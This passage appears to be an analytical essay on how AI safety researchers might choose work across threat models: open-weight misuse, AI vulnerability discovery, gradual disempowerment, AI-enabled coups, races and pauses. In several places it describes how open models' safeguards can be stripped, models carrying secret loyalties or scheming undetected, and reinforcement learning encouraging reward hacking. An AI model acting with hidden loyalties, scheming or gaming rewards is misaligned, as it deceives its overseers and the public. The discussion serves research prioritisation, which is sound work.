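If a developer publishes a model's weights, even a novice can get around the developer's controls. Forkast argued that users can quickly strip out Kimi K3's safeguards and run the model on isolated computers that nobody can monitor.

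| Kind of work | Individual using a closed model | State attacker | Anyone using public weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test what novices can newly do | Test how much time and money experts save | Must come before release |
| Safeguards on access | Strong, if the attacker has no other model | Weak | Users can remove them |
| Removing material from training | Helps, but defenders lose the skill too | Weak, because the state can train its own model | Survives release, unless users retrain the model |
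| Protecting weights | Keeps the other controls in force | Much more important | Too late |
| Defences in society | Help | Help, though a state has more ways around them | The main protection left |

According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, and it calls the danger from their growing hacking skills "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the estimate holds, keeping a closed model away from criminals delays them only for the months it takes an open model to catch up. The value of research on access safeguards then depends on what defenders do in those months.

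Martin rates war as the biggest threat in the report, ahead of totalitarianism and social decay. One route to war in the report is that automated military systems miscalculate and accidentally escalate a crisis. A researcher who accepts this account has good reason to work on nuclear command and control and little reason to work on chatbot refusals.

### What removing hacking material did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

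Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on controlling access. Instead, it tried removing material from training, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to build a hacking tool. It traced the skill to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

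Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

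The cuts therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the remaining improvement probably came with general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The obstacle for the gang in the example is mostly gone with or without the cuts.

Moonshot's stated aim was narrower, to keep public weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. It argued that the released model was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have been the better hacking tool of the two if Moonshot had not made the cuts. An attacker can now use DeepSeek's model instead and lose less than five points compared with the uncut K3.1 Pro, so the cuts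 do little to protect defenders.

All these scores come from Moonshot's own test, which measured the model as released. An attacker with the weights could try to train the missing skill back in. Removal may work better where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge, as might be the case with how to handle a particular pathogen. For hacking, this result gives researchers little reason to expect cleaner training data to replace other defences.

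### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. A month into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic concluded that the limit on security was now how quickly people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how quickly they could find them.

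The company's figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, show the problem. A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers as of 22 May, of which 97 had a patch. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 patches. The patched share had doubled to about 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The list of candidate flaws was much longer, at 37,966, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

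VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. It adds that Anthropic's ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because VulnCheck counted entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Comparing 12,000 findings with 15 fixes is also unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But on either count, most reported flaws remain unfixed.

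Another tool for finding flaws would mostly lengthen the list of candidates. Work on verification could help more, because bad reports take up the time of the people who write patches. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. VulnCheck reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment.

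Patching a flaw is easier when the people who find it also control the code. Companies using Anthropic's security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own software. But some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. That is a reason to pay for maintainers' time. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues for supporting the organisations that already fund open-source security. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was putting $35 million of credits into a fund for patching, automating patching, and software designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs are attractive because nobody has to find and fix those flaws one at a time.

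A patch protects only those who install it. Moonshot's test used flaws that were already public, and the released model could exploit four out of five of them. Once a flaw is public, attackers with such a model may need very little time to exploit it against anyone who has not updated. Research that gets updates installed within hours could therefore prevent more attacks than research that finds another thousand flaws.

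VulnCheck doubts the danger is that great. It tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks using those flaws, but weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find with their own models, because defenders found all 442 first.

### Whether to leave misuse to governments

People who work in national security already worry about misuse. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between April and July for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of these, 87% had worked or were working for the US government. When asked which threats from advanced AI to national security were greatest, 72% of respondents put adversarial misuse in their top three. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%.

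Specialists in weapons and cybersecurity were worried too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 70% of the experts on chemical and biological weapons expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of bioweapons development within three years, though only 25 people answered that part of the survey. Of the 42 cybersecurity experts, 57% expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term, although 88% expected AI to bring large gains for defence.

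These results can support leaving misuse to governments. If officials already rank it first and their agencies already test models for it, another safety researcher may add less by working on misuse than on scheming, which fewer people work on. Without governments' intelligence about attackers, an outside researcher can also only guess which step a terrorist group can't get past, and publishing a good guess might help the group.

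But a government can take a threat seriously and still lack the means to deal with it. Respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of depending on companies' claims, with no independent capacity for evaluation. Asked about shortfalls in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response. Governments also can't do some of the work themselves. They can require a company to filter its training data or protect its weights, but someone at the company has to know how. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach treats misuse, along with misalignment, as a problem for developers.

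Officials may also have a different attacker in mind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the result on misuse in terms of the erosion of US technological superiority and military cooperation between China and Russia. A government can take that threat seriously and still do little to stop a gang from misusing a downloaded model.

So the dispute is better settled task by task. Governments are well placed to gather intelligence, deter other states and stockpile vaccines. Safety researchers have more to add on evaluations, safeguards and training data, where more knowledge of how AI systems work is needed. However, the weakness of governments is no more a reason to work on misuse than on misalignment. The same respondents gave a median estimate of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and said that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign.

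Researchers who leave it to governments to prevent misuse also assume that governments won't misuse AI themselves. In one of Martin's scenarios, a state introduces surveillance that is necessary to stop people from using dangerous AI, then keeps it and uses it for permanent control.

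## Choosing work when the worry is gradual disempowerment, a seizure of power or a race

The AI systems that a state uses to keep its citizens under permanent surveillance may work exactly as the government intends, monitoring the people it chooses and hiding nothing from it. An alignment researcher who inspected these systems would find nothing to fix.

Gradual disempowerment, a seizure of power and a race can each end in catastrophe even if every AI system does what its operator wants. In gradual disempowerment, many operators make choices that suit them but that together leave people without influence. In a seizure of power, the threat comes from the operator. In a race, developers might all prefer to go more slowly, but none of them dares to slow down alone. More obedient models would not be enough to prevent any of the three, and they could make a seizure of power easier.

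### How people could lose influence without a takeover

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the economy, culture and the state mostly produce things that people want, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology needs believers who live long enough to pass it on. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

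Suppose AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. Each societal system then depends less on people. People also have less deliberate control over these systems, since a strike costs a company nothing if it doesn't need the strikers. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses in one system cause losses in the others. Eventually, without any AI rebelling at any step, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and they may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

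In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output and pay for work about 60%, so people are both the main buyers and the main producers. Firms that let AI choose investments and suppliers will act faster than firms whose managers check each decision, and will take business from them. Workers have less reason to learn skills that they expect AI to take over. People might stay rich while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. In a worse version, AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A researcher who relied on wages as a warning sign would therefore be falsely reassured until late in the process.

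Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an ideology could spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild early example of Sydney, a volatile, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies now slip into the role after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

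Governments depend on citizens for taxes and staff. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, and officials can use discretion when they apply a harsh law. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and automates its police has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its people.

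One of the three systems can correct another's failures and still leave people with less influence. If automation makes people poor, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then depend on AI companies for money, rather than on its citizens, and the citizens would depend on the state for theirs. People would no longer be poor, but they would have lost much of their influence over the state, which would have more power over them.

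Other remedies have the same weakness. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI media, the state gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct control of the state, whoever shapes culture can shape policy more easily. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising against any limit on automation, which increases their profits further.

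Rentier states are evidence for this argument, but they don't prove it. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so institutions can survive after a state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped to produce them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a fully automated state would not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might provoke enough resistance to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people have to resist early, before their labour and taxes stop mattering.

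### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. On its accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the usual hypothesis, which she calls decisive, that a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe.

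Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035. Convincing fake videos make it nearly impossible to tell what is true. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Governments adopt mass surveillance, citizens stop trusting institutions, and automated trading makes markets unstable. Each problem is survivable, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information start rioting, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

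The two accounts overlap, but different work helps in each. In Kasirzadeh's account, society breaks down, so anything that makes it more resilient helps, including backup power, better security and more reliable news. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the power supply can keep working and the economy can grow while people lose control of both, and backup generators do nothing to prevent that loss of control.

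Researchers usually class work on privacy, bias and misinformation as ethics, and work on extinction as safety. Kasirzadeh concludes that if ordinary harms can add up to an existential one, a researcher who works on misinformation may be reducing the same risk as one who studies superintelligence. Kasirzadeh proposes that local and regional bodies, similar to environmental agencies, oversee the slow risks, and that central control and international treaties address the sudden ones.

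One objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms well enough for the hypothesis to be useful. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is an advantage because it is realistic, and suggests using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. This answer is only partly convincing, because a realistic account can still leave a researcher unable to tell whether to spend the next year on misinformation or market instability. Until someone builds the simulations, the hypothesis supports nearly every project on AI's social effects about equally.

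### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of work, including better measurement. They want to track, for example, AI's share of economic output as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people still create. They suggest using the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. Machine-learning researchers could contribute evaluations of persuasive writing and emotional influence, since most existing benchmarks test mathematics, science and engineering.

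Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI's influence. A law could require human approval for critical decisions or restrict what AI systems may own, and a tax on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important industries. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Each limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind others. A researcher who starts out worried about gradual disempowerment can therefore end up working on races.

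A third group of projects would strengthen people's control directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better tools for forecasting and bargaining, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests in dealings too fast for people to follow. The last kind of work is basic research on how to align a whole society of people and AI systems, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". It needs economists, political scientists and anthropologists at least as much as programmers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion. It describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems, so much of the work has to happen downstream of the AI developer, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

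"Gradual Disempowerment" states that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. In Shah's terms, the paper offers a detailed risk model, but without a plan it is hard to judge how much any one project reduces the chance of catastrophe. Measurement is a sensible place to start because it would help even if the paper is wrong. If AI's share of output rises and people's influence over companies and laws does not fall, that would count against the paper's argument.

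### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem for us

Many alignment researchers think that a society with well-aligned AI would not drift into disaster, because everyone would have a capable AI adviser that was aligned with their goals and could foresee the problem. Christiano made an early version of this case in comments on Andrew Critch's post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), in which Critch argued that alignment was not enough. Christiano wrote that if developers learn to align an AI with one person, they can use similar techniques to align one with an organisation. AI systems that represent people can then take part in markets and democracies on their behalf, and could also help them negotiate and draft agreements. If society became too complicated for people to understand, the remedy would be AI that could understand it better for us, and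 building that AI is an alignment problem.

Critch replied that increasing everyone's individual agency does not automatically make society healthier, and might speed up its decline. He wanted AI systems to fit into society as well as serve their users, and to be structured so that outsiders could see they were fair and beneficial. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whether it was fair.

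An aligned AI might correctly warn a manager that automating her firm, while every other firm does the same, will leave people powerless. But even if she understands the warning and keeps her staff, her firm will fail if her rivals automate, and people will still lose power. The advice doesn't change her incentives. Christiano's point about negotiation is the better answer, because an AI that helped thousands of firms and several governments reach a binding agreement would change them.

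Whether alignment research helps against gradual disempowerment depends on what stops people from protecting themselves. If they mainly lack understanding and easy ways to bargain, aligned AI could supply both. If they lack bargaining power because nobody needs their labour any more, even an excellent negotiator has little to offer on their behalf. This is a reason to build AI negotiation tools early, while people still have something to bargain with. Few alignment teams would choose that work if they thought only about misaligned models.

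### A coup without soldiers

People who seize power have always needed the help of others, who can refuse. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to obey them, and a president who wants to ignore a court needs officials who will go along. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation. The report considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. In a summary, Forethought, the institute that published the report, says the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and warns that even established democracies are at risk.

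The report identifies three ways AI raises the risk. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve everyone but helps one person seize power. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power step by step until they can stage a coup.

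These advantages could help with several kinds of plot. Wiblin's 2025 interview with Davidson covers a military coup, in which plotters take over existing forces, and a plot in which a private group builds its own AI-controlled army. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances, perhaps without violence.

| Risk factor | What it replaces | Work that addresses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
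| AI staff loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who might refuse | Rules on what AI may do for those in charge; principles for government use |
| Secret loyalties | Recruiting conspirators, any of whom might talk | Audits of models; buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access to superhuman AI | Rivals with similar abilities | Sharing the best systems with several parties; closer oversight of AI projects |

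Davidson and colleagues recommend every remedy in the table, and some help against more than one risk factor. Using several suppliers, for instance, makes it harder for someone to control a whole army through loyalties hidden in one company's AI systems.

Technical researchers have most to offer on secret loyalties. Ordinary tests may miss a secret loyalty for the same reason they may miss scheming, and interpretability tools that could expose one might expose the other. A company's own staff can search for scheming, because the company wants to find it, but if the worry is a coup, the head of the company may have ordered the secret loyalty. The audit then has to include people the head of the company can't dismiss or deceive, and much of the research problem is how to let outsiders inspect a model and its training without leaking the weights.

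The rules also require a decision about what developers should align an AI with. A model that does whatever its operator asks would be very useful in a coup. Developers could train it to refuse orders that would help someone take power illegally, much as soldiers may refuse an unlawful order. Researchers who fear misaligned AI have a reason to hesitate over such training, because a model that overrules its operators on some political questions is harder to correct if its judgement is poor. However, a plotter who puts AI systems in control of an army has to trust them, and has few people left to restrain them. A coup could therefore let a misaligned system take power for itself, so researchers who fear one of these outcomes have some reason to prevent the other.

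Preventing a coup is harder to reconcile with preventing misuse. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, it kept the model from criminals, but it also gave a small group capabilities that everybody else lacked. Sharing the model with fifty partners is much safer than giving it to one, and the partners were mainly looking for software flaws. Still, safeguards that protect the public from criminals concentrate power in whoever decides on access. A plan to address both risks might give dangerous capabilities to many organisations that can watch one another, such as courts, legislatures, rival agencies and competing firms, but not to everyone.

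### Why a race lowers the value of good research

A technical result reduces risk only if researchers find it and developers use it. A rough estimate of its value is:

value = chance of a solution × chance that developers adopt it

Suppose a team has a 40% chance of finding a reliable test for hidden aims, and that running the test would delay each new model by a month. If developers are in no hurry, the chance that they adopt it might be 50%, so the chance that the test is both found and adopted is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In a close race, the chance of adoption might be only 5%, which lowers the combined chance to 2% even though the quality of the research hasn't changed.

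If the team's research raises the chance of a solution from 40% to 60%, the value in the race increases from 0.02 to 0.03. If somebody else negotiates an agreement that raises the chance of adoption from 5% to 25%, the value increases from 0.02 to 0.10. The agreement would also make other safety results more valuable if using them takes developers time or money. Someone who thinks a race is under way therefore has a strong reason to work on adoption, unless they are much better at technical research.

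The figures look worse if a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, because then every developer has to adopt the test. If three developers each have a 50% chance of adopting it, and decide independently, the chance that all three adopt it is only one in eight. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. Each will accept a month's delay more readily if it knows that its rivals are accepting one too, and an agreement is one way to let it know.

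The formula can also overstate the value of research. A technique that makes models more useful as well as safer might have a 90% chance of adoption, but companies would probably have developed it anyway, so a researcher should count only what her own work adds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that competition can make companies more likely to adopt responsible practices. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to attract staff, customers and good publicity. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice.

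This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see. It should work less well for practices outsiders can't see, such as a month of private testing. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### How Critch reordered the technical fields

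In his 2020 post, Critch applied this kind of reasoning to ten areas of technical research. He expected many organisations to run many AI systems, and about half his reason for writing was concern that progress on aligning one system with one person would not keep humanity safe. He scored each area out of ten for how much new work in it would help to prevent an existential catastrophe and for how neglected it was, and he called these scores entirely subjective.

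| Research area | Simplest setting it applies to | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Many people, many AIs | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Many people, one AI | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Many people, one AI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
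| Minimising side effects | One person, one AI | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | One AI alone | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Training many agents together | Many AIs alone | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning human preferences | One person, one AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new situations | One AI alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Critch put robustness to new situations and teaching machines what people prefer at the bottom of his ranking of research areas. Companies need both to sell products, so he expected companies to pay for them. He also thought progress in these areas would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties about it. A researcher who fears bad generalisation would instead put robustness near the top, and one who fears flawed rewards would care a great deal about teaching machines what people prefer.

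Computational social choice and accountability research rank near the top, though many alignment researchers would not have counted them as safety work. Computational social choice studies how algorithms can combine many people's wishes into one decision. Accountability research makes it easier to hold a person or company responsible for what their AI does. Critch compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to work with viruses, must follow standard safety procedures and must submit to outside audits. No such rules then applied to a company privately building a dangerous AI.

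Critch thought that technical work can bring such rules closer by showing that companies could comply with them. Suppose the public wants AI systems to explain their decisions. A company can say that this is impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but it is harder to refuse once researchers have published them. Critch called this work anticipating and legitimising "governance demands", and thought it the most important contribution that a computer scientist could make.

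Interpretability also scores 8, partly because organisations that can see into each other's AI systems should find it easier to cooperate. Nanda gave this reason too.

Christiano questioned the low score for robustness, and much of his disagreement with Critch was about how companies decide when to release a product. Critch assumed that they release it once it is reliable enough, so better research on reliability only brings the release forward and doesn't make the product any safer when it comes out. Christiano thought it more likely that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and release a product when it is good enough overall. Better research would then make products more reliable as well as earlier. Critch answered that reliability matters so much more than other qualities in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor.

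A researcher who sides with Christiano on this question about business could move robustness well up the list without changing her mind about how the catastrophe would happen. To support this, she could also use one of Critch's calculations. If people perform some AI operation a million times and want to be just 55% sure that none causes a disaster, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe. Critch used this to argue for understanding AI agents more deeply. Christiano replied that making sure a system keeps a property after training, in situations nobody tested, is basically the goal of robustness research.

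Another commenter, Daniel Filan, doubted that demands for regulation are reliably good. Existing companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that mainly keep out competitors. If that is common, the high score for accountability should apply only to research that supports well-chosen rules, and a computer scientist may have trouble judging which rules those are.

### Slowing down in late 2026

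If a race is the main danger, the most direct remedy is to slow it. That requires agreements and a way for each party to verify that the others are keeping them. Otherwise, a developer that honours an agreement may lose to one that breaks it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. One of his proposals was to give independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee inside each company, so they could check whether its stated safety measures are adequate and actually used. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has begun working with such evaluators. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

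On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

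The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long Anthropic's delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so most of the progress does too.

A waiting period does more, because it delays each model from helping to build the next. Anthropic is trying a rule that it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after the model is ready. Amodei would like legislation to set the period at 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it.

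| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from the same group's model, with wide uncertainty. The figures for the shorter period assume it stays in force throughout the rapid progress. Those for the longer period assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

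The training delay might have benefits that the 2 to 3 days do not measure. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it reduces the risk of misuse and of a rival catching up by theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted, and that might matter more than the delay.

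Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland doesn't expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the US lead over China allows. He therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, then a serious attempt at an international deal, and slow development only if the deal fails. What each wants done about the race thus depends largely on his views on misalignment. Domestic rules may be enough if alignment takes only months, but if it takes many years, the most valuable work is on a treaty with China.

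They also favour different rules. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak to avoid contested judgements. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a cap without agreeing on whether a model is safe, but they would still need to find the computers and work out what they were doing. How to do this is a research problem for engineers that has little to do with how a model works internally.

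OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding, which is a reason for limits even if alignment research succeeds completely.

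According to the same post, commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Limits agreed among a few leading companies could weaken that protection, especially if they also keep out newcomers. Someone who worries about coups would want outsiders to help set and enforce the limits, while someone who worries only about the race might accept whatever the companies can agree on soonest.

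*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed perplexity a week earlier as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Companies could easily compare results by measuring perplexity on the same text, provided that none of them had trained on it.

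If the only limit were on perplexity, though, a company that reached it could keep racing by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning also encourages reward hacking, so a rule meant to slow the race could increase the risk of misalignment.

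## Choosing work when several threat models seem likely

A researcher may have substantial credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in several threat models at once, but she has only one career in which to work on them. For example, a limit on perplexity might appeal to her if she worries only about races. If she also worries about reward hacking, she has to weigh one danger against the other.

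### Where the choice flips

A researcher can start by listing the threat models and her credence in each. For each agenda she is considering, she estimates how much good a year of work would do if each threat model were correct, using a common unit such as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. She lowers the estimate if many people already work on the agenda, because a newcomer then adds less, and raises it if she is unusually good at the work. She then multiplies each estimate by her credence in that threat model and adds up the results for each agenda. These totals are not very reliable, so it is more useful to find out how much her credences would have to change for a different agenda to come out ahead.

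Here is an example with invented numbers. Agenda X, research on making AI systems obey their developers, is worth 10 if misalignment is the main danger and 1 if gradual disempowerment is. Agenda Y, giving outside inspectors access to AI companies, is worth 4 either way. If p is her credence in misalignment and 1 − p her credence in disempowerment, then:

value of X = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

value of Y = 4

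X is better when 1 + 9p is greater than 4, so she should choose it if p is greater than 1/3. If she is twice as good at X as assumed, its value doubles and the threshold falls to 1/9. She should then work on X even if she thinks disempowerment is seven times as likely as misalignment.

| Change to the example | Value of X | X wins if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 + 9p | 1/3 |
| She is twice as good at X | 2 + 18p | 1/9 |
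| X is crowded, so she adds half as much | 0.5 + 4.5p | 7/9 |
| X is worth 6 under misalignment, not 10 | 1 + 5p | 3/5 |
| X does harm (−2) if misalignment is not the main danger | 12p − 2 | 1/2 |

The last row could apply if the other danger is a seizure of power, since more obedient AI would help the plotters.

People with very different beliefs can therefore rationally do the same work. In the original example, researchers with credences of 40% and 95% in misalignment both choose X, while researchers at 30% and 35% choose different agendas. Suppose researchers' credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average credence is then 1/2 among all researchers and 2/3 among those who work on X. If everyone is twice as good at X, the average among those who work on it falls to 5/9, so working on X is very weak evidence of what someone believes. Choosing work that goes against one's skills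 is stronger evidence. Someone who is twice as good at X and still chooses Y must put the probability of misalignment below 1/9, provided she reasons this way.

Hubinger has published credences that could go into such a calculation. In his post as evhub, he recalls that in early 2024 he saw a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. He gave 20–25% to another route, in which training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, produces agents that seek power. By late 2025 he had lowered the pretraining estimate to 1–5% and still found the other route the most concerning. If he still puts that route at 20–25%, it is between 4 and 25 times as likely as the pretraining route. Work that helps only against misalignment from pretraining would then have to be at least four times as effective to compete. A researcher can use even ranges this wide to rule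 out an agenda, though not to settle a close choice.

False precision is a danger in close choices. At a credence of 40%, X is worth 4.6 and narrowly beats Y. But if X is worth 6 under misalignment rather than 10, its value falls to 3, which is less than Y, and researchers have no way to look up the right figure. A researcher who finds that plausible numbers favor both options should admit that the calculation doesn't settle the choice.

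### A portfolio of easy and hard cases

Anthropic responded to this uncertainty with a portfolio of research meant to be useful across three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe (*Core views on AI safety*, 2023).

| Case | What it assumes | What Anthropic would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as training on human feedback, are largely sufficient | Bring beneficial uses sooner, reduce near-term harms, and perhaps help policymakers with structural risks |
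| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and get others to use them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system far more capable than people | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and raise the alarm so that institutions prevent dangerous AI |

All three cases concern misalignment, but which one is true affects how much the other worries matter. If alignment is easy, misuse and shifts in power become the main dangers. The more likely a researcher thinks it is that alignment is easy, the more reason they have to work on those dangers.

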